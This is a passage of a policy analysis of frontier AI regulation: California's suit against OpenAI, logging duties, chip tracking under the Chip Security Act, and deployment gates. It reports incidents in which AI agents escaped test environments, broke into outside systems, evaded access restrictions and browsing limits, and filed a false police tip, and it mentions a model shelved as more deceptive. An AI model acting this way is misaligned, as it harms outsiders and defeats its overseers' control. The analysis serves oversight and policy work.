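California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding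 weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports that evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions to the model, to keep a model under control during tests.

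The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, both far older than frontier AI. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still come into the case because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other statutes. California did not need an AI statute to bring its largest case against a developer, which gives some support to Dickinson's view that general law can deal with new technology. But the state acted only after the agents had broken into another company's systems, and it was still asking for basic facts four months later.

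General law can also fail to cover what is new about such an attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That Act punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and OpenAI says it never told its models to leave the test environment. If nobody intended the break-in, the Act may protect the victim much less than it would have against a human hacker. Hildebrandt and Tielemans thought specific law should fill this kind of gap. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would be specific to AI but would not prescribe how a developer builds the environment.

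Two days after the lawsuit, California published recommendations for changing its approach. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, and that developers report more kinds of incident. These proposals are not law, but Newsom has already signed bills that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors.

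State-set standards would stop a developer from weakening its own obligations and give auditors a better benchmark than the company's promises. The standards could require either results or methods. But if the state asks only for "adequate" safeguards, its lawyers will have the same trouble proving a violation that Europe's regulators had with TikTok's age checks.

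## Logging requirements

Logging has the strongest case among the mechanisms that legislators might require for frontier AI, because investigations depend on it and companies that keep logs can still choose how to make their models safe. Most developers already log their models' work to find bugs, so the cost of a mandate would be modest. But a US rule on stockbrokers' records became badly outdated, and in 2026 Anthropic found records in its own logs of incidents it had not noticed for months.

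### What a log of an agent's work holds

Suppose a hospital clerk asks an AI agent to move Maria Lopez's appointment to Friday, and the hospital has two patients with that name. A log of the work might look like this:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Input | The clerk's request and account, and the model version |
| 10:02:14 | Tool call | A search of the calendar for "Maria Lopez" |
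| 10:02:15 | Tool result | Two patients, with their dates of birth |
| 10:02:19 | Request for approval | Move the first patient's appointment to Friday |
| 10:02:21 | Approval | The clerk clicks "confirm" |
| 10:02:22 | Tool call | The change to the calendar |
| 10:02:23 | Output | A message that the appointment has moved |

A tool call is an instruction that the model sends to other software. If an agent moves the wrong patient's appointment, the hospital can use the log to find the mistake, undo it and see who approved the change. The developer can check whether other hospitals using the same model version had the same fault. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, also recommends tracking training runs and datasets, so that a developer can trace a fault to the data behind it.

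The log does not show why the agent chose the first patient. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can include it, but that text is another model output and may omit what decided the choice. The log also can't show whether the clerk read the dates of birth in the two seconds before clicking. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary logs are insufficient because they cover inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, while many serious failures come from how people delegate work to a system and oversee it.

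An agent that can run commands on a computer may also be able to edit the log. The developer therefore has to store the log somewhere the agent can't change it. Otherwise, the records may be least reliable for the sessions where the agent can't be trusted.

### Logging in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It mandates a specific mechanism, the log, but defines most of the log's contents by purpose. The log must cover events that help people notice when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and events that support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. The provider works out which events those are.

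For remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database, Article 12 sets a minimum list:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The list limits the intrusion on privacy because it does not require the police to keep face images of the thousands of passers-by who did not match. But if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the required log may contain little more than a record that the cameras were on.

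A fixed list can also mislead companies it does not cover. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, presents roughly these four items as the minimum for all high-risk systems. A recruitment tool that logged only these items might have no record of the candidates it rejected.

Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

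None of these duties applies yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. The duties also don't cover general-purpose models as such, so a frontier developer has to log a model's work under Article 12 only if it provides a high-risk system that uses the model. Meyers and colleagues point out that developers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duties after release, and that the Act doesn't require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that use their models. If an agent built on such a model causes an accident outside a high-risk use, the Act may not have required anyone to keep a log.

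The technical standards that would define a compliant log are unfinished. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, will define common capabilities for AI logs and a shared way of describing events. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, will cover logging under the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. The iTeh standards catalogue lists June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If the standards bodies meet that date, companies will have less than six months to apply the standard before the first duties begin.

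### The brokers' record rule

The closest precedent for a logging mandate is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires stockbrokers to preserve records of their business. In 1997 the SEC let them keep these records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, such as a recordable CD. This kind of format, known as "write once, read many" (WORM), stops a broker from quietly changing the record of a trade after a customer complains.

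According to the SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the agency had intended the rule to be technology neutral but had optical disks in mind. A broker that wanted to use anything else had to give 90 days' notice. Brokers later came to run their businesses on databases that they updated with every trade, and many copied records into a separate write-once (WORM) system only to satisfy the rule. The copies were hard to search, and the SEC acknowledged that its staff usually asked for them only when they suspected tampering.

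Industry associations petitioned for a change in November 2017. The SEC proposed one in November 2021 and adopted it in October 2022, and brokers had to comply by May 2023. The correction came nearly five years after the petition and 25 years after the original rule, even though the SEC didn't need Congress to make it.

Brokers may now use an audit trail instead of WORM. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that the system must keep a time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including, where applicable, who made it, and must be able to recreate the original record. Brokers can do this in the databases they already use. Then-chair Gary Gensler expected some firms to save money by no longer keeping separate records, according to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*.

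Some firms wanted a looser rule, like the one the futures markets regulator had adopted in 2017, which required "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. One trade group complained that the audit trail was itself a mandated technology. The SEC refused to loosen its rule further because it wanted a "specific and testable outcome". An inspector can pick an altered record and ask the broker to produce the original, but would find it much harder to prove that the broker's controls were not "appropriate".

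In effect, the SEC replaced a design standard with a performance standard and kept the old design as a safe harbour. This is a better model for AI than either the 1997 rule or a general duty to keep good records. But it doesn't ensure that everything important enters the record. In December 2021 the SEC fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million for failing to preserve business messages that employees had sent on personal phones. An AI agent may likewise act through a channel that its developer didn't think to log.

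### Claude on real websites

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled it in, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

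Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes this kind of incident and three other kinds. Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a browsing tool's limits. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

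Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the findings are all self-reported and that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had reviewed. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often such incidents occur.

A law requiring Anthropic to log its models' actions would probably have made little difference to the police, because the company already had the logs. A review of stored transcripts, begun in July, found most of the cases. A duty to review logs promptly would have helped if most of the 81 days passed before anyone found the tip. If Anthropic found it early and took weeks to tell the police, a deadline for notifying the people affected would have helped. State incident-reporting duties would probably not have covered a spam tip that injured nobody.

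### Reviewing the logs

Logs were still essential, as an earlier set of incidents shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The scan missed transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and then found the fourth case, from January.

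Under a six-month minimum like the EU's, a company could have deleted the January transcript in July, before anyone knew it mattered. The gap in Anthropic's own search came to light only during preparations to share records with an outsider, which is a good reason to give auditors access to logs.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per flagged transcript, the review would have taken one full-time employee about 77 years. A duty to have people read every log would therefore be unworkable. Software has to do most of the reading, but a model that reviews transcripts from closely related models may miss the same problems they do.

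The wider search found no other incidents as severe as the original four. But a review mainly finds what it is designed to look for, and Anthropic searched for severe cases before turning to less serious ones, like those in the October report. A law that only required companies to "review their logs" would let them decide what counts as a problem.

Legislators could require a result instead. For example, an auditor could secretly add 100 invented incidents to a company's transcripts, and the company would have to find at least 90 within a week, using whatever mix of software and staff it liked. Aviation authorities test airport screeners in a similar way, by hiding fake weapons in luggage. A company might tune its review to the auditor's favourite scenarios, as Volkswagen tuned its engines to the emissions test, so the auditor would have to keep inventing new ones.

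Even a quick review happens after the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. According to Rijo, Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. But the company already knew about those cases, and new ones will be harder to catch. It is too early to require such a tool by law, whereas a review duty would let companies adopt it or something better.

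### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

An agent that manages someone's email may read messages from hundreds of people who never chose to use it, and a full log copies what they wrote. This conflicts with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. The log also gives thieves another target, as the wiretap records at American telecom companies did.

One compromise is to keep the content for a short time and the record of actions for longer. After 90 days, say, a developer could delete the text of an email but keep its hash, a short string computed from the text. If the sender still has a copy, investigators can use the hash to confirm that the agent read the same words. The evidence is lost if nobody kept a copy, so the developer should have to preserve everything connected with an incident as soon as it suspects one.

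Text logs are cheap to store. A hypothetical service might run ten million agent sessions a day, each producing 200 kilobytes of text. Six months of logs would take up about 364 terabytes and cost about $7,300 a month to store, at $0.02 per gigabyte per month. If the law also required 200 screenshots of 500 kilobytes for each session, the bill would rise about 500-fold, to more than $3.6 million a month. Brokers' complaints about WORM point to the further expense of building and maintaining a separate system that nobody otherwise needs.

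Logs can also reveal trade secrets, such as a developer's hidden instructions to its model or its customers' plans. This is a reason to keep logs from the public, but a weak reason to keep them from inspectors. A broad secrecy exemption would invite disputes like California's current one with OpenAI over redacted messages. The SEC's rule is a useful model because it requires each broker with electronic records to name an executive or outside party who has access to them and promises in writing to give them to regulators if the firm does not. The broker must also produce records in a reasonably usable electronic format.

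Developers may worry most that logs will be used against them in court. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to record less, which strengthens the case for making logging mandatory.

### What to fix and what to leave open

A logging law should set requirements for whatever investigators cannot recover later and whatever a company has a reason to neglect. It can leave the engineering choices to the company.

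| Part of the duty | Fix | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Every action that affects outside systems or people, and every attempt that a safeguard blocked, with the time, model version, instructions and any approval | File format and recording method |
| Integrity | The ability to produce the original record after any change | WORM, an audit trail or something newer |
| Retention | At least a year for actions, and less for personal content unless it concerns an incident | Where and how to store the logs |
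| Review | A minimum share of planted incidents to find, and a deadline | The mix of software and staff |
| Notice | A deadline for telling affected outsiders | How to contact them |

Defining events by their effect would cover both an agent that clicks through a website and one that sends commands directly to other software. The one-year retention period is a judgement, but six months was too short for Anthropic's January incident. The logging duty should also cover testing and internal use, because the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI happened there and Article 12 would not have applied to them.

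The review targets belong in a regulator's rule rather than in the statute, because nobody yet knows what share of planted incidents a good review can find among hundreds of millions of transcripts. The regulator could run the test for a year without penalties, publish the results and then set a minimum. It should have to revisit the rule on a fixed date, so that developers don't have to petition for five years to replace a method that no longer makes sense.

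## Hardware-enabled controls on AI chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or around a chip that lets someone verify or limit where or how the chip runs. Legislators like the idea because chips are much easier to track than models. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Only a handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and a frontier developer needs buildings full of them.

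An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. At a sustained 40% of that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would occupy about 32,000 of these chips for 90 days. A government could count that many chips, which it could not do with copies of a file.

The US government often doesn't know where exported AI chips have gone. It has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. US companies design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories outside the country make them, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips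 into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because it starts from the cases investigators have found. If half of all smuggling stays hidden, the true total is twice what they have found, and if 90% does, it is ten times as much.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls with trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to foreign buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but often late. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

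### Timing a chip's reply

The leading proposal is to use a chip's response time to work out its location. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back, so the server can identify the chip. The server also measures how long the exchange takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* km there and back, so the chip's distance *d* from the server, in kilometres, is

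*d* ≤ 200*t* / 2 = 100*t*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and every router adds a delay.

A fast reply can show that a chip is near its approved address, but a slow reply alone cannot show that somebody has moved it. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 km away or from one across the street on a congested network.

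How fast a chip must reply depends on how far the server is from mainland China. No part of mainland China is within 1,000 km of Singapore, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there is enough to show that a chip is outside mainland China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in well under 2 milliseconds. Otherwise, the verifier would need readings from several servers and would have to check that the areas consistent with each reading overlap only inside Vietnam.

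*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds this method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export control. It also finds that a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap in the near future. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, reports that researchers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. A demonstration on willing owners' machines is still some way from a system that covers every exported chip, including those whose owners do not want to cooperate.

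### Usage limits and remote disabling

Other controls would restrict what a chip can do. A usage limit might prevent a chip from starting without a valid licence, or from connecting to more than a fixed number of other chips. Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, would let someone stop a chip from working after it is sold.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that regulators should require chip tracking and stop unlicensed chips from booting. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that tracking technology was readily available. Foster now plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a chip to have a licence to operate and to have that licence verified before it could connect.

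The components of a licensing system for AI chips are fairly mature. Phones and servers already check that their start-up software carries the maker's signature, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods for restricting where a chip works. Using a licensing system in AI data centres is a much bigger step, because an expired certificate or a broken licence server could halt thousands of lawful machines. Both this system and a kill switch for AI chips remain proposals. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports that Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

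### The Chip Security Act, draft by draft

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version on congress.wiki gave the Commerce Department 180 days to make exporters equip advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification". The bill has since changed a good deal.

| Draft | What must protect an exported chip | Deadline | Methods it lists |
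|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | None by name |
| July 2025, committee draft | The same | One year | Audits, company certifications, signal timing, others |
| March 2026, committee version | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of illegal diversion | One year | Similar |
| June 2026, defence bill amendment | The same, as far as the department's own recommendations support it | One year | Similar |

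The first draft of the *Chip Security Act* was already looser than a typical mechanism mandate. It required location verification but left the technique open, much as the wiretapping law CALEA requires a capability without prescribing a design. The decisive change came in a marked-up draft from July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which required exporters to sell chips "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one. Exporters could meet this requirement by having an auditor visit a data centre and count the chips, without changing the chips themselves. An August draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) loosened the requirement further, from a mechanism that implements location verification to one that "permits" it.

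The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 replaced the location requirement with a test based on its purpose. Under the new test, a mechanism qualifies if it "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Location is one kind of evidence of diversion, but a company can offer others.

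In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic attestations, by a US-based company or another trusted one, that all the chips are accounted for
- signal timing through a trusted server
- anything else that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

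The department would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It could vary the requirements by region and company. It could also waive the rules if they put too heavy a burden on American competitiveness and harmed national security, and if its other export powers had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips.

### Status in December 2026

The Chip Security Act is not yet law, but by July 2026 it was one of three chip bills heading for the Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The others were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

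Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, citing Bloomberg, that the full package could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably pass with it. The Act's final wording could still differ from the June draft.

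### What the looser wording gained and lost

The bill at first came close to mandating a specific mechanism, then moved toward a performance standard. This change answers some valid criticism. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objected that the 2025 bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. Some data centres, for instance, have no internet connection, so a server cannot time their replies, but their owners could now rely on audits. An American cloud company that runs its own buildings abroad could attest to its inventory without installing anything. If someone invents a better method, the department can accept it without going back to Congress.

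The drafters also gave exporters more time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Avellar co-wrote, defines a near-term method as one that companies could implement in about a year, so 180 days was probably too short.

The main loss is that nobody can yet tell what "reliable" means. Suppose, with invented figures, that exporters have sold 500,000 chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them. A test that catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. That might be reliable enough if a second check were cheap, but the test would be useless if investigators had to fly to Malaysia for every alarm. The June draft leaves that judgement to the department. Until the department writes its rule, a performance standard with no figure has much the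 same weakness as the GDPR's requirement for "appropriate" measures.

Another loss is that the accepted methods are not equally good. If an auditor comes every 90 days and a chip disappears on a random day, the auditor will discover the loss 45 days later on average. A daily signal would reveal it within about a day. Rehman, writing as a concerned member of the public and not as a lawyer, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, while nuclear inspectors also make unannounced ones. Company attestations are weaker still in one respect, because the company that lost the chips would be reporting on itself. The department could refuse to accept the weaker methods, but exporters will press for the cheapest.

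The reporting duty was first strengthened and then weakened. In 2025 an exporter had to tell the government if it obtained "credible information" that a chip had been diverted, which gave it little reason to look. The March 2026 version instead required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in order, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. This was an improvement because the exporter would have to report a chip that stopped responding, even without evidence of diversion. But the June amendment says only that the department's rule "may include" such a duty.

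The bill's main requirement also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If researchers later found a much better method, exporters could use it, but the department could require it only through a separate procedure for "enhanced" mechanisms, which could take about four years from enactment. A clause that referred to the state of the art at the time of each export would avoid this problem.

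### What CSET found about cost

CSET's 2026 study, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, offers a better definition of a reliable tracking method as one that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers applied these criteria to physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal timing. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and signal timing met all four. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

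The study recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the criteria. This would be a more detailed performance standard than the bill's. It would also be stricter, because inventory software doesn't meet CSET's criteria, while the bill accepts attestations that will often rest on a company's own inventory records.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every simulated scenario, signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. This result doesn't depend on a single guess about smuggling rates or salaries, though it still depends on the model's structure and the range of values the researchers tried.

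Spot checks often fail to detect small numbers of missing chips. Suppose an inspector checks 100 randomly chosen serial numbers at a site that should hold 10,000 chips. If 200 chips are missing, the inspector has an 87% chance of noticing at least one gap (1 − 0.98^100). If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 18%. Inspecting every chip would take far longer, whereas software can query all 10,000 every day at little extra cost.

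According to Feldgoise, signal timing has "serious limitations", and how much smuggling it would deter is unknowable. Its main use is to show investigators where to look, and the study recommends following up with inspections. This partly answers a doubt in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* about whether technical controls in chips can substitute for institutional enforcement. They can't, because a chip that stops replying is only a lead that BIS still needs people to follow up.

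### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

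Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Foster concedes that the staff never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips were in. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the tool mandatory for cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS uses its records in audits.

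It is therefore hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate, though the association's doubts remain reasonable for owners who don't. A tool that helps an honest company prove where its chips are may do much less against a smuggler, and Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. It is also still fair to call any system that would have to cover every exported chip "untested," but that is a reason to begin with a trial and publish its error rate. The 210-day study in the June draft could provide for such a trial.

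Both sides have money at stake. Tracking could cost chip companies sales, and the association has also warned that "complex, costly, and unproven" features could damage trust in American chips. GeoComply, whose business is verifying locations, was among the companies that signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Nvidia could also benefit if BIS comes to treat Fleet Intelligence as the normal way to comply, because smaller chip designers would then have to build something similar to what Nvidia already has.

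### The security objection

Nvidia also argues that any hidden way into a chip is a weakness, and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the same concern about location verification, and warns that new flaws could spread to allied countries that rely on American chips.

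Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location verification does not decrypt anything. It adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

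The first part of this reply is convincing. A function that signs a random number does not need access to the customer's data. Any added software can contain bugs, but this function is small, it need not be secret, and outside experts could examine it. A kill switch is far more dangerous, because someone who stole the means to operate it could shut down data centres that hospitals and banks rely on. The objection to location checks therefore applies much more strongly to the operating licences in Foster's next bill.

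The second part does not fit the June draft, which would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. The record would help BIS spot diversion, but it would also show where the world's AI data centres are. Foreign spies would want it, as they wanted the wiretap records stolen in the Salt Typhoon attacks. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory. If Congress agrees, it should also set security requirements for the database.

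The June draft responds to the security objection by stating that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, a physical change to hardware, or a mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. This is weaker than a ban because the same list preserves the department's other powers under export law. A future administration that wanted kill switches could look to those powers for authority to require them.

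### Chips in the right place

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip remotely. At the December 3 hearing, Scott complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips could pass a location check because they may be where the exporter said they would be. To stop this, a cloud company has to know who its customers are. Congress is addressing remote access through the AI Overwatch Act, and Nvidia says it already applies the Commerce Department's remote-access rules worldwide.

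The June draft also exempts all chips inside the United States, so it would place no new duty on a developer that trains its models there. OpenAI's agents could still have broken into Hugging Face even if OpenAI had known the exact location of every chip it used. Export controls may make the world safer by limiting how much computing power a rival government can get, but they don't make a model trained on legally obtained chips any less likely to help someone build a weapon. The Chip Security Act therefore can't replace duties on developers.

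Chips could still help regulators enforce domestic rules. Most frontier AI laws depend on how much computation a developer used, and regulators largely have to rely on the developer's own figures. They might be able to check those figures through workload verification, which confirms what kind of computation a group of chips has performed. It is less developed than location verification, and it could expose a company's methods if done badly. The 2025 bill would originally have required the Commerce Department to study workload verification and ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips. The July 2025 draft removed both topics, and the June 2026 text still omits them, although the department may add other methods to its study.

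## Deployment gates and shutdown controls

Legislators have also looked for ways to control models directly, because tracking a chip does not make the model running on it any safer. A deployment gate is a condition that a developer must meet before releasing or using a model. A shutdown control lets someone stop a running model. Both became pressing in the summer of 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline and OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test.

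### The parts of a gate

A deployment gate has a trigger, required evidence, a decision-maker and a consequence for failing. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before a developer sells access to such a model, it must send a regulator evidence that the model will not help an amateur break into a power company's network. The regulator has 30 days to decide, and the developer may not release the model if the regulator refuses.

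Small changes can make this a very different rule. If the regulator misses the deadline, for instance, the law has to treat the model as either approved or rejected. An understaffed regulator would let most models through under the first version and block most under the second.

Gates also differ in who has the last word:

| Form | What the developer does before release | Who decides | If the evidence looks bad |
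|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tells the regulator and hands over documents | The developer | Release can go ahead unless the regulator has another power to stop it |
| Required test | Runs a test and records the result | The developer, unless the law sets a pass mark | Release is illegal only if there is a pass mark |
| Approval or licence | Applies and waits | The regulator | No release |

Requiring notice is a small burden, but it only warns officials. Requiring approval gives them the most control, but they need to understand the evidence, and they have the lopsided incentives that Dickinson sees in drug regulators.

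A law can require a deployment gate without specifying the test. It might forbid release until an outside assessor accepts the developer's evidence that the model is safe enough, but leave open what that evidence must be. The developer could then replace an old test with a better one without waiting for an amendment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law of this kind, which would require developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities before public release and add adequate safeguards if they found any. In the most serious cases, officials could block or pause a release under "a fair and clearly defined procedure". The proposal does not specify a particular test, which is sensible while models can recognise many existing tests.

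### Gates in use today

Developers run most of the existing gates themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

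The decision shows that a company's own gate can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result, and it could have decided differently without breaking any rule requiring the model to be safe. A state law like SB 53 can hold a developer to a gate promised in its published framework, but the developer can revise that framework.

China has a compulsory deployment gate. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials review a service before they register it, so the filing works much like an approval. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee called for providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for models to refuse at least 95% of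 a sample of questions they should refuse. Compliance is easy to check, but a provider can train a model to pass the test. The test covers political content as well as safety. The measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China.

The EU does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model. This power works like a product recall and depends on the Commission finding out about the danger. The Commission has not yet used it.

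### An improvised licence

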